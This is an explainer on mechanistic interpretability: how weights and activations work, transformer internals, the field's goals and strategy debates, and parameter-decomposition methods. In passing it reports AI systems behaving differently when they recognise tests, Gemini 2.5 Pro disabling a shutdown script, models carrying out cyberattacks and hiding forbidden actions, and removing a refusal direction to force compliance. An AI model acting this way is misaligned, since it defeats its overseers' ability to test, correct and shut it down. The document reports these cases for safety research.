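# Mechanistic interpretability: weights, activations, and what a model's internals can show about guardrails and safety

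## What are weights, activations and inference?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compare this to a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns one list of numbers into another. In a large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the input list represents text, and the output list contains a score for every possible next word or piece of a word.

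A neural network computes with two sets of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, or parameters, are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next. The network computes the activations for each input as it runs. (Some writers, including Rai and colleagues, also call activations "representations".) A developer can store the weights in a file and distribute them. The network produces activations when somebody sends a prompt, and most of them are gone a fraction of a second later.

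### Training and inference

Training usually begins with random weights and a very large body of text. At each position in the text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A formula called the loss then measures how badly the network did:

L = −log p(the token that really came next)

The loss is zero if the network gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Calculus supplies the gradient, which is, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step the other way:

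W ← W − η · ∂L/∂W

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Repeating the step many times raises the likelihood that the network assigns to its training text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the objective for language models in general.

Qwen3-8B is a convenient example because its developer, the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, published both its weights and its dimensions. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models in this family trained on about 36 trillion tokens in three stages: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion with more science, mathematics and code, and finally hundreds of billions from long documents. Post-training for the larger models then included training on worked examples of reasoning, as well as reinforcement learning,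 which adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The smaller models learned largely from the outputs of the larger ones. Each stage produces new values for the weights, though the data and the loss differ.

Inference means running the trained network on an input to get an output. The program does the same forward computation as in training, but it doesn't compute a loss or gradients, and it doesn't change the weights.

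### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens. The steps below show how Qwen3-8B processes the prompt "She sat by the river bank".

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one axis for each number. Its direction is where the arrow points, regardless of length. The dot product of two vectors, a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Multiplying a vector by a matrix (a grid of weights) means taking its dot product with each row. Each row therefore acts as a direction, and each number in the result measures how strongly the vector points along that direction.

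A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Qwen3 has 151,669 entries. Every token has a number t, and the model looks up row t of its embedding matrix E:

x = E[t]

The row, a vector of 4,096 entries, is the starting value of the residual stream. The model keeps this stream as a vector at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, compares the stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token.

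Qwen3-8B then applies 36 layers in turn. Each layer has an attention step and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) step. Before each step, the layer rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size. In the formulas below, x̂ is this copy.

Attention moves information between positions. From x̂ at each position, the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v:

q = Wq x̂,  k = Wk x̂,  v = Wv x̂

OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a guide for developers, explains their roles with the same phrase about the river bank. The query at "bank" stands for what that token needs from its context. The key at "river" encodes what "river" represents, and the value at "river" holds the information that it can pass on. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

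share of position j at position i = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), over all j up to i

softmax(s)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The number d is the length of the query and key vectors, 128 in this model. The layer adds up the values in proportion to their shares, multiplies the sum by an output matrix Wo and adds the result to the stream at position i. A large share for "river" pushes the vector at "bank" towards the riverside meaning and away from the financial one. Each layer does this 32 times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and every group of four heads shares one set of keys and values. The queries and keys are also rotated according to position, so word order affects the result.

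Researchers use the confusing name "attention weights" for the shares, which are activations because the model computes them afresh for every input.

The MLP step works on one position at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out in contrasting it with attention. In its simplest form it is

n = ReLU(Win x̂),  x ← x + Wout n

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each entry of n is the activation of one neuron, or hidden unit. The neuron's incoming weights are a direction, and the neuron becomes active when x̂ points far enough along it. Its outgoing weights are a second direction, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each layer and uses a variant, the gated MLP, for which Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, give the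 formula. It multiplies two readings of the stream together, entry by entry:

n = φ(Wgate x̂) ⊙ (Wup x̂),  x ← x + Wdown n

Here φ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. Interpretability researchers look for features and circuits. Features are properties that the model represents, often as directions in these spaces. Circuits are sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

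After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix U. This gives a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(U x̂)

The program picks a token, perhaps "on", appends it to the text and runs the steps again for the new position. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds, all with the same weights.

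The dimensions account for nearly every weight in the model. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives the number of weights in a stack of gated MLPs as three times the stream width, times the number of neurons per layer, times the number of layers. For Qwen3-8B that comes to 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 × 36, or 5.4 billion weights. The attention matrices add 1.5 billion, and the embedding and unembedding matrices add 1.2 billion. The sum matches the total of 8.19 billion that *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists. About two thirds of the weights belong to MLP neurons.

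### Changing an activation and changing a weight

A network with two hidden units is enough to show why the distinction matters to anyone looking for faults. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  output = h₁ + h₂

The network has six weights: (1, −1) into the first unit, (−1, 1) into the second, and an outgoing weight of 1 from each. Its output is the distance between the two inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the same identity, abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), to study how networks calculate absolute values. The table shows the effects of two ways of interfering with the first unit.

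| State of the network | Input | h₁, h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (3, 1) | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Intact | (1, 4) | 0, 3 | 3 |
| h₁ set to 0 during this run | (3, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Next run, no interference | (3, 1) | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Outgoing weight of h₁ set to 0 | (3, 1) | 2, 0 | 0 |
| Outgoing weight of h₁ still 0 | (1, 4) | 0, 3 | 3 |

Setting the activation h₁ to zero makes the output wrong for that run only. The weights are unchanged, so the same input gives the right answer the next time. Setting the first unit's outgoing weight to zero affects every later run in which x₁ is larger than x₂, because the network now returns 0 for those inputs. On the input (1, 4), however, the damaged network has the same activations and output as the intact one, because the first unit is inactive for that input. Someone who recorded only that run would see no sign of the fault. Even on (3, 1), the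 hidden activations look normal and only the output is wrong.

An observer who read the six weights would see the fault immediately, but could not tell from them which unit was active on a given run, because that depends on the input.

Faults and changes in large models can occur in either the weights or the activations. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports an experiment that changed activations while keeping the weights fixed. For each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, the experiment added a multiple of the neuron's outgoing weights to the residual stream and asked the model "Who are you?" This has the same effect on the stream as raising or lowering the neuron's activation directly. Without a push, the model replies that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it answers "I am a smallpox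 virus." Of 884,736 replies, 34,220 (about 4%) presented the speaker as someone or something other than an AI. This count is approximate because another language model sorted the replies with no human check. The pushes were also strong, at up to 1.25 times the typical length of the stream vector.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead damaged a 27-billion-parameter model's weights by overwriting eight rows of one MLP output matrix with random noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of the entries. The damaged copy solved none of the mathematics problems in their test. Its accuracy at clicking the right spot in a screenshot was 0%, compared with 93% for the intact model.

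That fault is obvious because the damaged rows add noise to the stream at every token. A fault like the one in the two-unit network is harder to find, and more worrying for safety, because testers may never supply the inputs that trigger it. Some designs make such faults even harder to find. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token, because its MLP steps use only 8 of 128 blocks, known as experts. If the model never selects a faulty expert while processing a prompt, the fault does not affect the activations for that prompt.

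### The two compared

| | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| What sets them | Training, or a direct edit | The weights and the current input together |
| How long they last | Until someone trains or edits the model again | Mostly a fraction of a second; keys and values for as long as the system stores them |
| How many there are in Qwen3-8B | 8.19 billion, whatever the input | 442,368 neuron activations per token, plus the stream, queries, keys, values and attention shares |
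| Who can see them | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise the developer and those it admits | Whoever runs the model on machines they control |
| What changing one does | Affects every input whose computation uses it, until someone reverses the change | Affects the current run, including later tokens that draw on it |

The number of activations grows with the text. After about 18,500 tokens, the length of a long report, Qwen3-8B has computed more neuron activations than it has weights.

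The Qwen Team released Qwen3 under a licence that lets anyone download the weights, run the model and record every activation. Customers who use a closed model over the internet receive its text but can't see its weights or activations. Research on the internals of the strongest closed models therefore has to be done by their developers or by outsiders to whom the developers give access.

### Why a chat does not change the weights

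ChatGPT does not learn from prompts on an ongoing basis (University of Sydney, 2025), although people often suppose that chatbots do. Replying to a message is inference, which involves no gradient or update step, so the weights are the same after a conversation as before it. A developer may later train a new version on new data, but that is a separate process that produces a separate set of weights.

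A model can use a name mentioned twenty messages earlier because the earlier messages are still part of its input. With each new message, the application supplies the conversation so far, and attention at the new positions uses the keys and values from the old ones. Providers store these keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them every time. *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, notes that without caching the system would reprocess the full history on every turn.

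Storing keys and values is safe because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later text cannot change what the model has already computed. If a user extends "She sat by the river bank" with "on a cloudy day", the model computes queries, keys and values for the new words only and applies the new queries to the stored keys. Changing an early word can affect everything after it, so OpenAI reuses a cache only where the beginning of the new prompt exactly matches the stored one.

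For each token, the cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, per layer and per shared set of heads. In Qwen3-8B that is 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers per token, which *Positions Are Not Facts* also lists. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 128,000 tokens fills about 19 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes that the weights take up at the same precision. For Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model from Meta, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives a cache size of 66.1 gigabytes at the same length. Newer designs save space. In Qwen3.6-27B, according to *Minima-KV* (2026), only 16 of the 64 layers keep keys and values for every token, while the other 48 compress earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. That state is also a set of activations, separate for each conversation.

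Cached activations remain after a run ends, but only for a short time. OpenAI's newer models keep them for a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours, depending on what the customer chooses. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Anthropic holds them in memory for 5 minutes or 1 hour and then deletes them. The text is the lasting record of a conversation, and the provider can rebuild deleted activations by running it through the model again.

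Assistants that recall a fact from last month usually rely on text as well. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys memory systems of this sort, which save information outside the model and bring it back in later sessions. These systems change the assistant's behaviour from one month to the next without changing its weights.

The same survey covers research systems that update weights after deployment. Feng and colleagues keep most of a model fixed but let the matrix Wdown in its MLPs change during inference. The method takes one gradient step after each chunk of text, and it worked best with chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) likewise trains a model on the text it is reading, so that the weights store information from that text. Fan and colleagues use no gradients. They gave their 27-billion-parameter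 model tools to inspect and rewrite a copy of its own weights, and its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. In five of the first eight sessions with a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit and kept the original weights.

Systems like these would complicate any safety check that relies on the weights. An inspector who examines an ordinary model before release can assume that users will get the same weights. If the weights change during use, the inspection covers only the version the inspector examined. With Feng and colleagues' method, two conversations that began from the same file could soon be running on different weights.

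## What does mechanistic interpretability study, and to what end?

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast mechanistic interpretability with two other ways of making AI systems understandable.

Some researchers build models that people can understand from the start. A bank might score loan applicants with a short formula, such as 2 × years in work − 3 × missed payments, and a rejected applicant could see exactly why they were rejected. But the designer has to keep such a model simple enough to read. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies networks produced by ordinary training, which nobody designed to be readable and which can have billions of weights.

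Other researchers attribute one of a model's decisions to parts of its input. For an image classifier, they can calculate the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to each pixel and make a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. For the sentence "She sat by the river bank", a similar method might show that "river" had a large effect on the next-word prediction. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out which attention heads moved information from "river" to "bank", what later layers did with that information, and whether the same heads do the same job in other sentences, none of which the attribution method would show.

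### Features and circuits

The features that a model represents can be properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", or of its own processing, such as "the model knows facts about this person". Researchers often treat the residual stream x as roughly a sum of feature directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction for feature i, which training fixes, and fᵢ is the feature's strength, which varies with the input. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. This is one reason they look for features in directions that combine many neurons rather than in single neurons.

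*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes induction heads as an example of a circuit. They help a model continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is A B A B A. At each position, an attention head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to the stream, so the stream at each B records that an A came before it. At the final A, a head in a later layer computes a query that matches this record, so it attends to the earlier Bs and raises the score of B as the next token. Researchers usually define a circuit for a narrow task like this one and check that its components alone perform nearly as well as the full model on it.

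### A disputed name

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" during the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image classifiers that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. In the first article, the researchers aimed to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". At the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which a growing number of researchers distrusted, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished circuit analysis from them. Several of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021 they gave the field its first explicit definition, which introduced the comparison with reverse engineering a program.

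Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The strictest covers only work that identifies causes inside the network, which requires interventions; correlating activations with behaviour is not enough. A looser technical meaning covers any study of a model's weights or activations. The term can also refer to research by the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety, or to all interpretability research.

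Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not qualify, because an explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises A B A B A as a repeating pair and how it gets from attending to the earlier Bs to predicting another B.

The community meanings reflect some friction between two groups of researchers. Researchers in natural language processing had been relating model behaviour to neurons, layers and attention patterns since about 2016, and had their own workshop by 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, newcomers from image research took up language models without engaging with this community, and often reinvented its methods. Funding and attention have since given the older group reasons to adopt the newer label. The technical ambiguity matters more for anyone weighing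 a safety claim, because a paper with "mechanistic" in its title may report only that some activation rises when a model lies, without any intervention to show that the activation contributes to the lying.

### Starting from the parts or from a concept

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. The two-unit network from the previous section is small enough to illustrate all three. Its natural parts are the two hidden units. A researcher can tell from the weights that the first unit measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and the second how far x₂ exceeds x₁. If this description is right, silencing the first unit should make the output wrong only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and it does. If the prediction had failed, the researcher would have had to revise the description or divide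 the network differently.

Each step is much harder in a language model. Polysemantic neurons may be the wrong parts to study, and methods that search for better ones, such as sparse autoencoders, reproduce the activations only approximately. A researcher who describes a part using the inputs that activate it most may miss what it does on other inputs. Validation can also mislead, because when a researcher disables one component, others sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair, and an important component can then seem to do nothing.

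The opposite route starts from a concept and looks for it in the model. To find a direction for "this is a test", a researcher can run the model on prompts that resemble tests and on prompts that resemble ordinary use, then subtract the average activations:

d = average activation on test prompts − average activation on ordinary prompts

A probe trained on the same two sets would serve a similar purpose. The researcher can then subtract a multiple of d from the stream as the model runs (x ← x − αd) and see whether its behaviour changes. This intervention is called steering.

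Starting from a concept takes less work, and the result already has a name. But this approach finds only what researchers thought to look for, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that in earlier language research, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Decomposition, by contrast, can find things nobody expected, such as directions that track whether a model has learned any facts about the person or place being discussed.

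### Five practical aims

Sharkey and colleagues list five practical uses for this knowledge, each of which needs its own standard of success: monitoring models, modifying them, predicting their behaviour, improving them, and extracting what they have learned.

| Aim | What would count as success | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Activations reveal a harmful plan that the output and written reasoning do not, with few false alarms | A lie detector that works only when the model writes that it should lie |
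| Modifying | An intervention changes the chosen behaviour across many prompts and leaves other abilities intact | A model that stops mentioning tests but still behaves differently in them |
| Predicting | Researchers say beforehand what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, and are right | An explanation that fits only past behaviour |
| Improving | Knowledge of internals makes training or inference better than ordinary methods could at the same cost | A gain that cleaner training data would also have given |
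| Extracting knowledge | People learn something new from the model and can confirm it independently | A list of concepts that people already had |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes tests that come close to several of these standards. For monitoring, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. For prediction, they can work out the smallest change to a prompt that should stop a deceptive act, and try it. A claim about mechanism can also imply a prediction. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

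A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the DeepMind team, shows what improvement might involve. Every example in their training data contained a misleading cue, and the task was to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. To do this, they removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training.

### How complete does the understanding have to be?

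These aims require very different amounts of understanding. A monitor might need only one direction that reliably tracks deception. To predict what a model will do on any input, a researcher would have to know every mechanism that some input could set off.

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety depends on knowing how a trained system works as a whole, which a divide-and-conquer approach doesn't show. In the two-unit network, for example, if the first unit is faulty, an inspector who understands only the second will find nothing wrong, but the network will still fail whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. With a complete explanation, the inspector wouldn't need to guess which inputs to test.

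Researchers can in principle measure an explanation's completeness by replacing a model's activations with the values the explanation predicts and seeing how much of the model's performance remains. By that standard, the field has long been far from its goal. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from the early days of dictionary learning (the approach behind sparse autoencoders), a sceptic objected that existing work failed to explain much of what models could do, but added that it is hard to be confident that a new field won't work.

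On December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which involves large models, long written reasoning and many steps of action. The obstacles they listed include superposition, self-repair and a persistent approximation error in dictionary learning. When a model writes thousands of tokens and calls outside tools, the computation to explain also extends far beyond a single run of the network.

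Their other, more hopeful reason was that recent models showed evaluation awareness and other worrying behaviour that earlier ones had lacked, so researchers could work on safety problems directly. The leading example in Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had seemed to behave perfectly in alignment tests, but misbehaved in about 8% of cases once researchers steered it away from recognising the tests. They did this using a direction from a single pair of prompts, despite a very incomplete understanding of the model.

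The team now chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models, and tries the simplest methods first, which often don't involve internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and saw that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model complied every time.

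The post presents complete reverse engineering as one bet among several, to be judged by results on tasks, rather than as useless. Robert Wiblin gave a bleaker account when he introduced an interview with Nanda that year, reporting that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

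Lindsey thinks mechanistic interpretability is needed partly to explain why models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

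This last point complicates DeepMind's advice of a year earlier. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the confusion was visible in the text. If later models write out less of their reasoning, the case for studying activations to build better monitors gets stronger, but a complete explanation is no easier to reach.

### The reply to the pragmatists

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to the DeepMind post, argues that the pragmatic turn favours work that beats black-box methods, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards. Interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of studying internals, which their black-box competitors avoid. The reply's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised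 Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text. The critic objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description, and that the first copy may make things up.

DeepMind's team has a partial answer, since a proxy task such as finding a model's hidden goal can itself test understanding. But someone might find the goal through a clever series of questions without learning how the model works.

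A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that researchers can rarely foresee what a major discovery will be good for. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, and a rule that work must prove useful within ten years might have discouraged him. Nanda and his co-authors concede that this might be true and want some of the field to do curiosity-driven work, but they think it already attracts too many people. Their post also contains some evidence for the commenter's view. It describes Lindsey's team as unusually successful at open-ended exploration and says that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check.

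In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that AI models can be understood in detail. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata had long been pessimistic about this but changed his mind after returning to Inception v1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responds to both cars and cats, and had seemed to mix unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cars and cats share. If so, the neuron detects one coherent feature, and researchers had described it wrongly.

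Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata could accept that figure and still be right that the work is possible, since it measures how much remains to be done. The work is daunting even for Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, because a complete explanation would have to cover what each of its hundreds of thousands of neurons detects and how they work together.

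## What can be learned from the weights alone?

The two-unit network from the first section is small enough to understand without running it. Its weights give h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and output = h₁ + h₂. If x₁ is larger, only the first unit is active and the output is x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is larger, only the second is active and the output is x₂ − x₁. If they are equal, the output is 0. The output is therefore always

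|x₁ − x₂|

which is the absolute difference of the inputs. This holds for (3, 1), for (1, 4) and for pairs that no tester would think of, such as (−7,000, 0.2). Running the network on a million inputs would establish only what it does on those million.

### Why large networks are harder to read

The argument above considered each case separately. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the rest is multiplication and addition. Two units allow at most four combinations, and 20 units allow over a million. A single layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons. These neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so the cases don't have sharp borders. The output of each layer also becomes part of the input to the next.

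Individual weights also mean little on their own. In the two-unit network, each incoming weight multiplies x₁ or x₂, whose meanings are known. In a transformer, most weights multiply or write to entries of the residual stream, which have no fixed meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that if one rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the individual weights would all change but the model would behave exactly as before.

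The residual stream also combines the outputs of far more neurons than it has entries. By the halfway point of Qwen3-8B, 18 layers with a total of 221,184 neurons have added their outputs to a vector of 4,096 entries, or 54 neurons per entry. Some researchers avoid part of this problem by training new models in which most weights are zero, but anyone examining an existing model has to find structure in dense matrices.

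### An attention head as two matrices

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, made progress by multiplying matrices together before trying to interpret them. They studied small transformers that had attention steps but no MLP steps. An attention head has four matrices, Wq, Wk, Wv and Wo, but only two products of these matter. Leaving aside the division by √d, the score that position i gives to position j is

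qᵢ · kⱼ = (Wq xᵢ) · (Wk xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ,  where W_QK = Wqᵀ Wk

(The expression xᵀMy means the dot product of x with My.) After softmax has turned the scores into shares, the head adds the following to the stream at position i:

sum over j of (share of position j) × W_OV xⱼ,  where W_OV = Wo Wv

The query-key matrix W_QK determines where an attention head attends, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what it copies from there. Doubling every entry of Wq and halving every entry of Wk would change both of those matrices but none of the attention scores, which is a good reason to study their product, W_QK, instead of either one alone. In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, such as Qwen3-8B, W_QK is different for each distance between the query and the key.

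In a one-layer model of this kind, xⱼ comes directly from the embedding of token j. Researchers can therefore include the embedding and unembedding matrices in the multiplication to get two tables. One gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other gives the effect of each attended token on the score of every possible next token.

Take an invented head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. Its weights produce a query of 2 for "in" and "at", a key of 3 for "keep" and a value of 1 for "keep". All other tokens get zeros. The output weights turn a value of 1 into an extra 4 points each for "mind" and "bay" as the next token. Multiplying out gives:

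| Earlier token | Score from "in" | Score from "at" | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" | 6 | 6 | +4 | +4 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the text "keep this in", the attention scores at the last position are 6, 0 and 0. Softmax gives "keep" a share of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 2), or 0.995, so the head adds 3.98 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay". It does the same after "keep this at". This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the word the head attends from ("in" or "at") affects only how much the head copies, not what it copies.

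Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this type in real one-layer models, including the "keep" example. A person with the two tables can predict such a mistake before the model makes it. The tables also contained useful patterns. For example, when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text, one head raised the score of "nes" after "K", as in "Knesset".

Most heads mainly copied the tokens they attended to. To measure this, the researchers calculated the eigenvectors of each head's output-value table, which are the combinations of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of themselves. A positive multiple means, roughly, that attending to those tokens makes the same tokens more likely to come next. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. However, a head whose multiples are all positive can still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to.

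The method explains how a one-layer model works but leaves an enormous amount to read. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. With Qwen3's vocabulary, each would have 23 billion, nearly three times the number of weights in Qwen3-8B. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding how to look things up in a large database without being able to hold all its contents in your head.

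With a second layer, heads can read what earlier heads wrote. The weights suggest which ones do, because the product of an earlier head's output-value matrix and a later head's query-key matrix is unusually large when the later head reads from the earlier one. In one two-layer model, only one first-layer head had strong links of this kind, and the second-layer heads that read from it were induction heads. Qwen3-8B has far more pairs to check, with 1,152 heads and 645,120 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting chains of three or more. It also has MLP steps, which hold most of its weights. The matrices in an MLP step can't be multiplied into one because there is a nonlinear function between them.

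### Splitting the weights into parts

Much of the field responded by studying activations instead. In a summary of its recent work on weights, Goodfire objects that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into parts so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

The two-unit network shows what a good split looks like. Write its six weights as one list, with the incoming weights of each unit first and then the two outgoing weights:

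(1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) = (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1)

The parts, which here are the two units, add up to the original network. When x₁ is larger, the first part alone gives the right output, and when x₂ is larger, the second part does. But in a language model, one mechanism might be spread over many neurons and layers, and one neuron might belong to several mechanisms.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this type, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It starts with a set of candidate parts, each as large as the whole network, and adjusts them to meet three goals:

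- The parts should add up to the original weights.
- A few parts should be enough to reproduce the output on any input. APD uses gradients to estimate which parts matter most for the input, runs the network with only the top few, and penalises any difference in output.
- Each part should be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks for which they knew the right answer. One network stored five features in a two-dimensional space, and APD recovered all five directions almost exactly, though the parts were about 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisations could have found at most two parts. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a part for each function, although some parts also helped slightly to compute another function.

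But APD needed as much memory for each part as for the whole network, and it worked only if researchers guessed well how many parts each input would use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into the simplest possible matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far its input points along v and outputs that amount along u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can separate mechanisms in superposition. A small trained network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, runs the model, and penalises both changes in the output and high values of g. The output should therefore stay the same whether a subcomponent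 with an importance of 0 is fully present, partly present or absent.

Removing unused subcomponents by random amounts guards against two errors. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that always removed all the "unused" subcomponents together could miss that these two are active. It could also create a separate subcomponent for each training example, which would reproduce every output without revealing how the model works. If unused subcomponents can reappear at random, these extra ones interfere with one another and spoil the output.

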